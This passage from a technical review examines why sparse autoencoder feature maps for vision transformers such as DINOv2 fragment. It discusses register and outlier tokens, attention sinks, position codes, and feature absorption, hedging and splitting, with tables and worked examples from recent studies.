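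Removing outliers from the patches doesn't ensure that the patches determine the network's output. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. They restricted the class token in the last attention layer to either the patches or the registers, and compared each result with the normal output. The patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly in the small and base models, but in the giant model the registers alone came closer than the patches did. For one photograph, the patch-only output was unrelated to the normal output (cosine similarity −0.009).

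A horse feature without gaps in the giant model would therefore show which patches hold information about the horse, but the network's summary of the image might come from the registers. Smooth maps are good evidence about the patch tokens but weaker evidence about what the network uses. Fel and colleagues trained their dictionary on the base model, which doesn't have this problem.

### Sinks in vision-language models

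Language models also have attention sinks, typically at the start of the text, so sinks in a vision-language model can arise in both the vision transformer and the language model. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) identifies both kinds in LLaVA-v1.5-7B by extreme values in a few fixed dimensions.

The vision transformer's sinks and the language model's visual sinks seem to be largely separate. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that some image tokens have extreme values at layer 2 of LLaVA's language model, in a pattern similar to that of text sinks, and suggests that the language model learned this behaviour during its earlier training on text. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), the language model pays little attention to the vision transformer's sinks. The language model's own visual sinks are nearly the same in every image, with a cosine similarity above 0.95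 even before its first layer.

Jiang and colleagues found some leakage in a related model, LLaVA-Llama-3-8B. Outliers from the vision transformer appeared as spots in the language model's attention, and the spots vanished when a test-time register absorbed the outliers. The evidence for this is a set of example images. The model's average score on eight benchmarks was 46.2 both with and without the register, so the spots may affect how an attention map looks much more than they affect the model's answers.

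In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of detecting sinks in ten vision-language models to find out what makes an image token a sink. The only one that worked was measuring how closely the token's key matches the text sink's key. When they removed the excess match, the attention returned to the text sink and the model's answers stayed the same. The attention these image tokens receive is therefore a poor guide to which parts of the image the model relies on.

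An SAE on the language model's layers could learn features for the extreme values. These features would fire on sinks in every photograph, regardless of what is in the patches, and produce stray spots. Sinks explain less naturally why the bench feature in Qwen2.5-VL also covered grass, because a lawn is a continuous region and changing only the SAE's loss removed the error. Marking the sinks on that feature's map would settle whether they caused the error.

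### Features that fire only on registers

The dictionary by Fel and colleagues shows what an SAE learns when the backbone has registers. They trained it on all 261 tokens per image from the base DINOv2 with four registers, using 1.4 million ImageNet images. Their variant of the top-k rule keeps the highest scores across a batch, so the number of active features can vary between tokens, with a budget of eight per token on average.

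To make the features more stable between runs, Fel and colleagues restricted the dictionary. Each vector d has to be a weighted average of real activations:

d = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₘcₘ, with all sᵢ ≥ 0 and s₁ + … + sₘ = 1

The vectors c are 128,000 cluster centres, computed from the activations before training. Training adjusts the weights s, so no dictionary vector can leave the region that real tokens occupy. After 50 passes through the data, the dictionary of 32,000 features had an R² above 88%.

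For every feature, the researchers measured how its activity is spread over the 261 token slots. If pₜ is the share of the activity in slot t, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

A feature's entropy across token slots is zero if it fires in a single slot, log 4 ≈ 1.4 if it fires evenly across the four registers, and log 261 ≈ 5.6 if it fires evenly across all 261 slots. Most features had high entropy, so they weren't tied to particular slots, but hundreds fired only on registers. Only one feature fired exclusively on the class token, and it did so in every image, much like a label for that token.

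The register-only features respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur, lens distortion and artistic style. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) gives independent evidence that registers hold information specific to each image. Its decoder reconstructed images from DINOv2's four registers alone, including recognisable versions of a terrier and an aircraft wing. The authors picked these examples after seeing the outputs, so typical results may be worse.

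A register-only feature has an empty map because it never fires on a patch. A backbone without registers has to store information about blur or lighting elsewhere, and the probes by Darcet and colleagues suggest that some of it ends up in a few background patches. A blur feature would then fire on isolated patches of sky or wall that have nothing visible in common. A matching dictionary trained on DINOv2 without registers could have confirmed this, but Fel and colleagues did not train one.

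Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of token in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They trained separate SAEs on registers and on outliers from the small DINOv2, and had a vision-language model describe the patches on which each feature fired most. The model described register features as high-level concepts and outlier features as texture and background. These descriptions don't necessarily contradict the finding that outliers hold image-wide information, because outliers form on plain background, and pictures of their patches will show texture and background whatever the tokens contain.

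Varma and colleagues also defined outliers as the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms. Every network has outliers by this definition, even the small DINOv2, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found none at the output. The tokens labelled outliers in this experiment may therefore have been fairly ordinary.

Their ablations have a similar weakness. Removing the five strongest register features reduced the similarity between the original and altered patch representations by 48.2%, compared with 0.3% for outlier features. But removing the five weakest active register features reduced it by 47.1%, so the damage evidently doesn't depend on which register features they remove. Varma and colleagues suggest that the network fails once it loses more than one register. Replacing the registers with an imperfect SAE reconstruction could by itself have caused much of the drop.

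### The holes that outliers would leave

Based on these findings, feature maps for local content, such as sky or wall, should have isolated holes at the outlier patches, and maps for image-wide properties should have isolated stray activations there. Most of these errors should lie in plain background, often near the border, with only a handful per image. They should first appear at the layer where the outliers form and disappear when registers absorb the outliers.

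Also, if a patch has lost its local content, the features for "sky", "blue" and "smooth" should all fail there. When the top-k rule creates a hole, one local feature is instead displaced by other local features active on the same patch. Researchers could tell these causes apart by overlaying the maps of several features on a map of the norms.

Outliers don't account for the other forms of fragmentation. Two or three outliers in a wall of 60 patches might leave a few specks, but they wouldn't divide the wall among four features or give a rabbit's ears and face separate features. Outliers generally leave objects intact, though a large uniform surface, such as the side of a white van, may be an exception because outliers form where neighbouring patches are similar.

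Outlier patches would have little effect on the usual scores. If a horse covers 60 patches and an otherwise perfect horse feature misses two of them because they are outliers, its F1 falls from 1 to 0.98. Something other than outliers must be responsible when a feature misses a third of the horse.

Outliers can also distort the SAE's training, because squared error gives long vectors more weight. If 2.37% of the tokens are ten times as long as the rest, they contribute about 71% of the total squared length, so training strongly favors reconstructing them well at the expense of ordinary patches. This could affect maps throughout the image, including inside objects, so the prediction of isolated holes applies only to the outliers' direct effect.

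### SAEs with and without registers

Delisle and Tan (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained the same SAE on patch tokens from three variants of the base DINOv2: the original, the original with an untrained register, and a version trained with four registers. Each SAE had 6,144 features, with an average of 32 active per token.

| | No registers | Untrained register | Trained registers |
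|---|---|---|---|
| Longest token relative to the median | 57.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of variance along the main direction | 96.2% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Unexplained variance, all directions | 1.3% | 41.5% | 42.8% |
| Unexplained variance, without the main direction | 34.3% | 42.9% | 44.1% |
| Features that recur with another random seed | 28.8% | 13.8% | 15.9% |

The main direction is the first principal component, the direction along which the tokens vary most. Without registers, it accounts for nearly all the variance because a few tokens have very large norms. The SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, so its R² is 98.7% even though it fails to explain 34.3% of the variance in the other directions. Those directions hold only 3.8% of the total variance, so the unexplained part is about 1.3% of the total.

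R² values from backbones with and without outliers therefore can't be compared. The same caution applies to dictionaries that include register tokens, like the one by Fel and colleagues. If registers have norms as high in the base model as in larger ones, they may account for part of that dictionary's R² of 88%, although it is also larger and was trained on far more data.

Registers did not make the remaining variance easier to reconstruct, and the share of features that recurred with another seed fell by almost half. The share was probably higher without registers partly because some features point partly along the main direction and so resemble each other. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction from the original model's activations before training, the share fell to 16.6%, about the same as with registers.

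Their experiments on language models suggest another way outliers could produce holes. On tokens with extreme activations, about 63 of an SAE's budget of 64 active features leaned towards the main direction. If this also happens in vision transformers, hardly any active features are left for "sky" at an outlier, even if the token still holds some information about sky. Such a hole would be an artifact of the SAE. A probe for sky, trained only on the outlier tokens, could show whether the information is still there.

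The vision experiment used only 512 training images from CIFAR-100, whose tiny pictures become blurry when enlarged. Neighbouring patches in such pictures are unusually alike, which may make outliers more likely. This could help explain why Delisle and Tan found extreme norms in a model where Baxevanakis and colleagues found none. Another possible reason is that Delisle and Tan measured at a middle layer instead of at the output.

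Delisle and Tan didn't examine activation maps. No published study appears to have measured holes, F1 or roughness for the same SAE on a backbone with and without registers. Untrained registers would allow a clean comparison because they leave the backbone's weights unchanged.

### Broken maps in a network with registers

There is strong indirect evidence that high-norm patches are not the general cause of fragmentation. Mencattini and colleagues found holes and divided regions in a DINOv2 model that has four registers, after discarding the register and class tokens. In the base model with registers, the largest patch-token norm that Delisle and Tan measured was only 1.7 times the median. High-norm patches are therefore unlikely to explain broken maps in such a network. They could still add holes in backbones without registers, including the CLIP models on which many vision SAEs are trained.

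Registers may also introduce a small error. *Object Context Leaves a Halo* (2026) describes an experiment that placed identical background patches in different surroundings. In DINOv2 with registers, tokens within about 16 pixels of an object changed 8 to 20% more than tokens at the same image position when the object was far away. The difference was largest in the middle layers and faded towards the output. Without registers, distance from the object had almost no effect. Since a patch is 14 pixels wide, an object feature read from a middle layer might extend about one patch beyond the object's outline.

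## Position codes: features tied to one part of the image

Every patch token also holds information about where its patch lies in the image, so two patches of the same lawn have different vectors if one is at the left edge and the other at the right. An SAE has to reconstruct this position information along with the rest of the token. In principle, it could therefore split the lawn between two features even though the network represents both patches as grass.

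### Absolute and rotary codes

Reordering the tokens fed to self-attention only reorders its outputs, so networks need a position code. DINOv2, like the original vision transformer, uses a learned absolute code. It adds each slot's position embedding to the patch vector once, before the first layer. Later layers add to the token instead of replacing it, so the code remains unless a layer cancels it.

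DINOv3 and many other recent models use rotary codes, which add nothing to the tokens. Inside each attention head, the network groups the numbers of every query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the patch's row or column. If a query q in column a turns by aθ and a key k in column b turns by bθ, their dot product is

(R(aθ)q) · (R(bθ)k) = q · R((b − a)θ)k

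where R stands for rotation. The result depends only on the offset b − a. The values, which the head averages to form its output, don't rotate. Position therefore affects only how much attention one patch gives another, but it does so again at every layer.

Rotary codes express only offsets, but Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) found that networks using them recover absolute position from the edge of the image. Their paper, *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, compared four networks of each type. After four layers, linear probes identified the row or column of a border patch 95–100% of the time, compared with 14–56% for interior patches. A border patch has no neighbours on one side, which gives the network a fixed point of reference.

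### Position from layer to layer

How long position survives in an absolute-code network depends on its training. Mannes and colleagues shuffled the contents of the patches before the first layer and left the position codes in place, so a probe couldn't guess a patch's location from sky or grass. They then trained probes to pick the exact slot out of 196, where guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time:

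| Network | After 2 layers | After 6 layers | After 11 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 100.0% | 44.7% | 8.1% |
| Classifier with heavy data augmentation | 99.9% | 86.3% | 35.3% |
| Classifier with sharpness-aware training | 100.0% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| DINO | 96.6% | 79.7% | 68.8% |

Using a probe on DINOv2, Fel and colleagues could identify a token's exact slot almost perfectly up to layer 8, after which accuracy collapsed. The number of dimensions occupied by the probe's weight vectors for the 256 slots fell steadily with depth, to about two in the last layers. Tokens thus go from holding something like a separate label for each slot in early layers to holding roughly a horizontal and a vertical coordinate in late ones.

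*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) compared the base DINOv2 model with a supervised classifier of the same size on 5,000 images. In both, exact position became harder to recover, with accuracy falling to about 20% in the deepest layers. The average tokens for each position still formed a flat two-dimensional sheet in DINOv2, with neighbouring positions next to each other. In the supervised network, this sheet had shrunk almost to a line by layer 5.

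Losing the exact slot doesn't mean losing the rough location. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, measured rough location in output tokens with 100 electron-microscope images of materials, which have no natural top or bottom. For each image, they fitted a linear probe for the horizontal and vertical coordinates on about 2.5% of the patches and tested it on the rest. They repeated the measurement on pure noise. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and values near or below zero mean that the probe found nothing useful:

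| Network | Position code | R² on microscope images | R² on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (small+) | rotary | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 (small) | absolute | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 (base) | absolute | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Masked autoencoder | absolute | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Segment Anything | absolute | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| CLIP | absolute | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| EVA02 | rotary | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| Supervised classifier | absolute | 0.07 | −0.05 |

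Both types of position code appear at both ends of this table, so the type of code alone doesn't determine how much position information reaches the output. Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest that self-supervised training preserves position. Two models fit this explanation less well. Segment Anything learned from labelled outlines, although it started from a masked autoencoder. In the classifier with sharpness-aware training, exact position was still readable 91.3% of the time one layer before the end. Whatever the explanation, position is a much more plausible cause of fragmentation in DINOv2 and DINOv3 than in CLIP.

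### Features for rows, columns and sides

When tokens contain position information, an SAE can learn features for it. Mannes and colleagues trained a top-k SAE on the tokens after two layers of each of the four networks in the first table. Each SAE had 3,840 features, with k = 64. For each feature, they averaged its activation maps over many images, then divided the mean activation in its most active row by the mean over the whole grid. They did the same for columns. A feature that fires evenly across the grid scores 1, and one that fires in only one of the 14 rows scores 14.

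The search found 18 to 24 positional features per network. In the first classifier, nine row features and nine column features each covered a band one or two patches wide, and together the bands covered the grid in order. Each band stayed in the same place whether the photograph showed cockatoos, a golf cart or a volcano.

The network depends on these features. Mannes and colleagues swapped the features' activations between patches of the same image, adding back the SAE's reconstruction error so that nothing else changed. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than replacing the activations with those from the same position in another image, which lowered it by at most 0.7 points. However, these features don't carry all the position information. After the researchers set them to zero and added the error back, a probe still identified a patch's exact position 57–93% of the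 time.

Positional features in these SAEs were active on 14–31% of tokens, while the median feature was active on fewer than 0.5%. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes similarly dense features in language models, some of which also track position.

Fel and colleagues found three dense features in their DINOv2 dictionary that fire weakly across the whole dataset. They mark the left, right and bottom of the image, which are broader regions than the row and column bands. This fits the two-coordinate code of the late layers, which no longer has narrow bands for features to represent.

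A minority of features in the same dictionary fire only in a narrow part of the grid, such as the left edge or the bottom. Fel and colleagues suggest that these may come from what remains of the position code, from biases in the training photographs or from simple geometric patterns. Biases in the photographs could produce such features without a position code, since grass, for example, is usually at the bottom. Showing that the position code is responsible would require moving the grass to the top of the image and checking whether the feature still fires.

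The high entropy of most other features doesn't prove that they are independent of position, because confining a feature to a broad region lowers its entropy only slightly. A feature that fires evenly over the left half of the grid and nowhere else has an entropy of log 128 ≈ 4.9, not far below the maximum of 5.6. A "left half of a horse" feature could therefore appear fairly independent of position.

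A similar limitation may explain why two studies of rotary networks seem to conflict. Mannes and colleagues found no comparable row or column features in these networks. The most selective feature scored 3.4 in one network and 1.8 in DINOv3, against averages of 5.2 to 9.8 in the absolute-code networks. Yet Pawlowsky and colleagues found individual numbers in DINOv3's output tokens that rise almost linearly from one side of the image to the other. Such a ramp scores only 2 on the selectivity measure, because its highest value is twice its average. A feature that covers exactly half the image also scores 2. Mannes and colleagues also read DINOv3 after four layers, while Pawlowsky and colleagues read its output, where the positional signal is stronger. DINOv3 could therefore have left and right features without having row or column features.

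### How position can cut an object in two

Suppose a horse stands across the middle of a photograph, and the token for each patch consists of two numbers. The first represents "horse" and the second represents horizontal position, with positive values on the left. The token is (1, 0.6) for a patch on the left half of the horse and (1, −0.6) for a patch on the right half.

With one active feature per token, a shared horse feature in the direction (1, 0) reconstructs both patches as (1, 0). This omits the position and leaves a squared error of 0.6² = 0.36 on each patch. A dictionary with one feature along (1, 0.6) and another along (1, −0.6) reconstructs both patches exactly. Training to minimise reconstruction error favours the second dictionary if there is room for the extra feature, and the horse will then appear as two features that meet near the middle of the image.

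With two active features per token, a shared horse feature becomes possible again:

(1, 0.6) = 1 × horse + 0.6 × left

(1, −0.6) = 1 × horse + 0.6 × right

Here "left" is the direction (0, 1) and "right" is (0, −1). They must be separate features because an SAE's activations can't be negative. Fel and colleagues found such pairs in DINOv2, with nearly opposite dictionary vectors for concepts such as left and right.

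A larger budget makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the two half-horse features still reconstruct both patches perfectly. Training a top-k SAE only on reconstruction error therefore doesn't favour either solution. A penalty on the sum of activations favours the half-horse features. With features scaled to unit length, a half-horse feature needs an activation of √1.36 ≈ 1.17, whereas the activations in the shared solution sum to 1 + 0.6 = 1.6.

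A limited dictionary size, however, favors the shared solution. To represent 100 kinds of object on two sides of an image, the divided solution needs 200 features and the shared one needs 102, which leaves 98 features free to reduce errors elsewhere. This advantage matters less in a large dictionary, such as the 32,000-feature one for DINOv2, which has more room for separate features for common objects on each side.

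The strength of the position signal matters too. If the second number were 0.1 instead of 0.6, ignoring it would add an error of only 0.01 per patch, and almost any other use of a feature would reduce the error more. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found position mainly around the third to fifth principal components of a single image's tokens. So the largest differences within an image are in content, but position still explains more of the variance than most other directions.

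K-means clustering is similar to an SAE that can use only one feature per token, because it assigns each token to a single cluster. When Pawlowsky and colleagues clustered DINOv2's tokens for a microscope image of an alloy, the clusters divided the uniform material by location, in a radial or vertical pattern. They chose this image to illustrate the problem. On ordinary photographs, clusters from DINOv2 looked much like those from a version of the network with little positional information in its tokens, so position probably has a weaker effect on the photographs that most SAE studies use.

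SAEs can activate more than one feature per token, and the dictionaries described above did learn separate positional features. If about 20 such features each fire on 14–31% of tokens, then roughly three to six of the 64 features active on an average token represent position. The rest can represent the object regardless of where it is. The DINOv2 dictionary allows only eight active features per token, so each positional feature takes up a larger share of them. It could displace a weak object feature and leave a hole in that feature's map, just as "horse" dropped out where a leather strap crossed the animal's flank.

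### Tokens without position

Position could also explain the smooth regions that follow objects when researchers colour each image patch by the first few principal components of its DINOv2 token. These regions seem to count against fragmentation. If neighbouring tokens were alike only because their position codes are alike, the smoothness would be little evidence of objects, and an SAE would have no coherent object signal to find.

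Fel and colleagues tested this by removing from each token every component along the position probe's weight vectors. The colours of a rabbit photograph still changed smoothly and followed the animal's outline. The tokens of one object therefore stay connected for reasons other than position. The test was a visual comparison on an example image and did not measure how much smoothness remained.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* uses a simpler way to remove position. It splits each token into three parts:

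token = overall average + position part + content part

A token's position part is the average token in its slot across all images, minus the overall average, and its content part is the remainder. Linear probes trained on the content part identified the slot no better than chance at any layer of either network. This result is nearly guaranteed, because the subtraction gives every slot the same average, which leaves little difference between slots for a linear probe to detect.

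The subtraction removes some content along with position. Photographs often have sky at the top, for example, so the average token there partly represents sky. The subtraction also can't remove combinations of content and position. If DINOv2 had a direction specifically for "horse on the left", much of it would survive. Such combinations are plausible because the same study found that attention in DINOv2 often matches the content of one token with the position of another, more so than in the supervised network.

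Pawlowsky and colleagues replaced DINOv2's position code with ALiBi, which lowers the attention between two patches in proportion to the distance between them. They measured distances as if opposite edges of the image were joined, so there were no borders to serve as reference points. They then trained the altered network to reproduce the original network's tokens.

Those target tokens contained position, but the new network could hardly reproduce it. R² for location on the microscope images fell from 0.86 to −0.06, and the same treatment of DINOv3 lowered it from 0.97 to −0.31. The altered DINOv2 may still encode some position on other images, since its R² was 0.26 on photographs of textures. Setting the four most positional numbers in DINOv2's tokens to zero had lowered R² only to 0.84, so the signal is spread over many numbers.

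When Pawlowsky and colleagues plotted the altered DINOv2's tokens by their first three principal components, the tokens still varied smoothly from patch to patch, in line with the rabbit test. The altered network could also separate kinds of object. With a linear readout for segmentation on ADE20K, the original DINOv2, the ALiBi version and a version without any position code all had average IoUs between 0.235 and 0.240. Position thus seems to add little information about what each patch contains. However, the ALiBi version did worse on large objects. When the researchers enlarged a photograph of a dog, the ALiBi version's tokens became more sensitive to local colour and texture, while the original's tokens stayed similar across the dog's head. Removing position could therefore cause another kind of fragmentation.

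### More active features near the centre

CLIP's output tokens contain little positional information, but location still affects how SAEs encode them. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on every layer of a CLIP model that divides an image into 7 by 7 patches. With an ordinary penalty on activations, 300 to 700 features were active on a patch token, with more active near the centre of the image than near the edges. This difference was present from the first layer to the last.

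Joseph and colleagues suggest that central patches contain more information. People usually put their subject in the middle of a photograph, which could produce the pattern without any influence from the position code. CLIP's low scores in the location test support that explanation, at least for the last layer. Running the same SAEs on shifted photographs would distinguish the two explanations, because an effect of content would move with the subject.

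If the number of active features does depend on location, an object that extends to the edge could lose its feature there and appear cut off. A top-k SAE can't produce this pattern because it gives every patch the same number of active features. Joseph and colleagues didn't examine the maps of individual objects or measure whether this loss occurs.

### How much fragmentation position can explain

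A division caused by position has a recognisable shape. In the late layers of DINOv2, the position code varies smoothly over the grid. If the code runs from 0.6 to −0.6 over 16 columns, as in the horse example, neighbouring patches differ by only 0.08. Reconstructing one patch with its neighbour's position then adds a squared error of 0.0064, far too little to justify a different feature. Position could therefore divide a large object or a wall along a fairly straight line, but it is unlikely to leave isolated holes or make the strongest feature alternate from patch to patch. In early layers, where the code distinguishes single rows and columns, the pieces could be narrow strips.

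Such a division would lower F1 but barely show up in roughness, the other usual score. A feature that covers the left half of the grid has very low roughness. But if horses appear equally often on both sides, a feature for horses on the left activates on only half of the horse patches, so its F1 can't exceed 0.67. Position could therefore contribute to low F1 scores even where the maps look smooth.

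There is some evidence that dictionaries usually avoid this. The whole-object features that Beattie and colleagues found for "person" and "toilet" came from DINOv3, the model family with the strongest positional signal in the table above. But their SAE had hundreds of active features per patch, so it could easily encode position in separate features.

Mencattini and colleagues found fragmented maps in DINOv2 using tokens that contain position information. When they averaged the tokens in each slot over many images, the averages still formed a recognisable picture of the grid. The maps became more coherent when they changed only how the dictionary was trained, leaving position in the tokens. Position therefore doesn't force the maps to fragment, though it may make fragmentation more likely under the ordinary objective.

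We don't know how much of the fragmentation position causes, because none of these studies removed position before training a dictionary. Mencattini and colleagues describe no such step. Fel and colleagues removed position only for their colour pictures, after they had trained their SAE on the full tokens. Mannes and colleagues edited positional features in SAEs that had already learned them. The studies that subtracted slot averages or retrained with ALiBi report no dictionaries for the resulting tokens.

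Measuring the effect of position would take little compute. A researcher could compute the 256 slot averages for DINOv2, subtract them from the tokens, and train the same SAE with the same seeds on the original and the altered tokens. If position splits objects into separate features, the altered dictionary should have fewer pairs of features that respond to the same content on opposite sides of the image, and its best features should have higher F1. The difference should be largest at small budgets. Position would be ruled out as the cause of the holes and the patchwork if they remained after the subtraction.

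Even without retraining, moving an object within the image would help identify why it is split between features. If two features split a horse because of position, the boundary between them should stay at the same place in the grid as the horse moves. If one feature represents the head and the other the body, the boundary should move with the horse.

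## A rabbit divided into ears and face: feature splitting

Position codes would divide an object at a fixed place in the image, but some divisions follow the object's own parts. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show two SAE features on a photograph of a rabbit, one marking the ears and the other the face. Both maps are tidy, but neither feature covers the whole rabbit. The researchers use the picture to argue that single directions are the wrong building blocks for a dictionary.

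This is feature splitting, a term from work on language models, where a "mathematics" feature in a small dictionary may split into separate algebra and geometry features in a larger one. Holes appear when a dictionary has both a general feature and a more specific one, and the general feature doesn't activate wherever the specific one does. Splitting alone need not cause them.

### How a "dog" feature loses the head

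Suppose a network represents "dog" and "head" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. The token for a patch on the dog's flank is just dog, and the token for a patch on its head is dog + head. A dictionary with one feature for each direction reconstructs the head patch exactly, with both features at strength 1. The ordinary sparsity penalty is then 1 + 1 = 2.

Another dictionary might contain a merged "dog head" feature that points halfway between the two directions. Scaled to length 1, its vector is (dog + head)/√2, so

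dog + head = √2 × "dog head"

The reconstruction is still exact, and the penalty is only √2 ≈ 1.41, so training favours the merged feature. The "dog" feature must be inactive on the head because the merged feature already supplies the dog direction there. The "dog" feature's map therefore covers the body but not the head.

In a top-k SAE, the merged feature takes up one of the k places instead of two, which leaves a place for something else on the patch, such as a collar. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls this incentive "feature composition" and notes that a merged feature can reconstruct equally well with fewer active features.

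Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the resulting silence feature absorption and proved that it lowers the loss. In their proof, a number δ between 0 and 1 measures how much of the general direction the specific feature has taken over. If the two concepts occur together with probability p₁₁, and the general concept occurs alone with probability p₁₀, the expected penalty is

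p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where absorption is complete. (The proof lets the merged vector be longer than 1, so the cost of a head patch falls to 1 instead of 1.41.)

The proof assumes that the specific concept never occurs without the general one. Heads don't quite meet this condition, since cats have them too. Chanin and colleagues simulated a case where the specific concept occurred alone 5% of the time. The general feature fired at 0.67 on tokens with both concepts and at 1.00 on tokens with only the general one. In another simulation, with the specific concept present, the general feature fired at 0.22 when the general concept was at full strength and not at all when its strength fell to 0.75. On an image, partial absorption would look like a dim area with a few spots where the feature doesn't fire at all.

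### From spelling to images

The clearest real example comes from Google's language model Gemma 2, where one SAE feature detects words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81 but doesn't fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires instead. Its vector points only slightly towards "starts with S", but it fires about five times as strongly as the general feature usually does, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed this component from the "short" feature, the feature no longer had much effect on the model's spelling. The model was still using the general concept for "short", but in the dictionary that concept was part of the "short" feature.

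Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common with wider dictionaries and smaller sparsity budgets. With a small budget, first-letter features also tended to be precise but miss many words, which is the same kind of error as a horse feature that misses parts of the horse.

Vision SAEs show absorption as well. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested SAEs trained on visual data for pairs of a general "parent" feature and a specific "child" feature. One of their scores is the probability that the parent is active when the child is active:

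P(parent active | child active)

If "dog" is always inactive where "dog head" fires, the score is 0. A second score detects a softer form, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child grows stronger. This score is the rank correlation between the parent's strength and that of its strongest child. Grandien and colleagues report that both forms systematically damage the hierarchies these SAEs learn. Their scores don't use the positions of patches, so they show that the mechanism occurs in vision but don't measure how many holes it makes in a map.

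A gap caused by absorption should coincide with a part or subtype, such as the head, and the feature active there should have a vector that points partly towards the missing concept. The strap on the horse's flank is different because "leather" displaces "horse" there without containing any of it. The experiment on "short" could also be repeated on patches by training a linear probe for "dog", finding the patches where the probe succeeds but the "dog" feature fails, and removing the probe's direction from whatever feature is active there. If a segmentation readout then stops labelling those patches as dog, the network does represent "dog" in them, and the SAE has absorbed it into the other feature.

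### Why a smaller dictionary doesn't help

Wide dictionaries absorb more, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrow ones have a different problem, called hedging. When a dictionary has no room for a separate feature for some concept, an existing feature can lower the reconstruction error by including a little of that concept.

In the simplest simulation, an SAE with one feature had to reconstruct two concepts. The second concept occurred in 20% of the cases where the first did, and never without it. The best single feature was a mixture, aligned about a quarter as strongly with the second concept as with the first. Raising the sparsity penalty didn't help, because the mixture fired no more often than a feature for the first concept alone would have.

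| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | wider | narrower |
| Relation between the concepts | one implies the other | any correlation |
| Likely effect on a map | holes in the general feature | faint activity on related things |

The last row applies their results to images. Benches often stand on grass, so a narrow dictionary with a feature for benches and none for grass might learn a bench feature that also responds weakly to lawns. The bench feature in Qwen2.5-VL resembles this, but that SAE had 114,688 features, which should be more than enough to include one for grass, so hedging probably wasn't the main reason. Hedging can't be ruled out completely, because Chanin and colleagues still measured some in Gemma 2 with 65,536 features, the largest size they tried.

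When two concepts rarely occur together, a feature for one can also include a negative amount of the other. The feature then activates less when both are present, which could leave a hole in its activation map where an image contains this unusual combination.

The Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones and requiring each to reconstruct the token on its own. General concepts end up in the innermost dictionary, where specific features can't absorb them. But the innermost dictionary is very narrow, and Chanin and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs hedge more. Adjusting the weight of each level improved the balance between absorption and hedging but eliminated neither.

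### When worse features reconstruct better

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, treat splitting and hedging as two results of the same pressure. They describe an SAE by three quantities. The rate is the average number of active features, and the distortion is the squared reconstruction error. Polysemanticity measures how far the features are from the true concepts:

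P = average over features of (1 − c²)

where c is the feature's cosine similarity to the true concept it matches best. A pure "dog" feature contributes 0. The merged "dog head" feature has a cosine of 1/√2 with both of its components, so it contributes ½.

Their general theorem is that a tighter limit on P can never lower the rate needed to reach a given distortion. This is nearly true by definition, since an additional restriction can't improve the best solution. To find out when a tighter limit raises the rate, they assume that the true concepts are perpendicular, that each is either present or absent, and that every feature is a plain sum of concepts.

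Take 100 patches under these assumptions. Thirty show a dog's head, 20 show another part of a dog, 10 show grass, 5 show a dog's leg on grass, and the remaining 35 contain none of these concepts. The dictionary has room for two features. If each patch uses whichever features fit it best, every concept that the reconstruction omits or wrongly adds contributes an error of 1:

| Features in the dictionary | Total error, one active per patch | Total error, up to two active |
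|---|---|---|
| dog, head | 45 | 15 |
| dog, grass | 35 | 30 |
| dog head, grass | 25 | 25 |
| dog head, dog | 15 | 15 |

If only one feature can be active per patch, the best pair is "dog head" and a "dog" feature that does not activate on heads. If two can be active, the pure features "dog" and "head" reconstruct the patches equally well, but they need 85 activations over the 100 patches, while the split pair needs 55, so any penalty on the number of active features would still favour the split pair.

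Under their assumptions, when the budget is unlimited, the error and the number of activations add up to the same total for any pure features. In the example, that total is 100, the number of times any concept occurs, and "dog" and "head" reach it with an error of 15 and 85 activations. Merged features can have a lower total because a single activation removes two units of error. The split pair has the same error of 15 but only 55 activations, for a total of 70.

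How often concepts occur together decides which dictionary is best. With two active features, "dog head" and "dog" beat "dog" and "grass" if

p(dog, head) > p(grass) + p(head, grass) + p(dog, grass)

where each probability refers to patches with exactly those concepts. In the example, this is 0.30 > 0.10 + 0 + 0.05. The same inequality shows that splitting doesn't require a large dictionary, since here it occurs with only two features.

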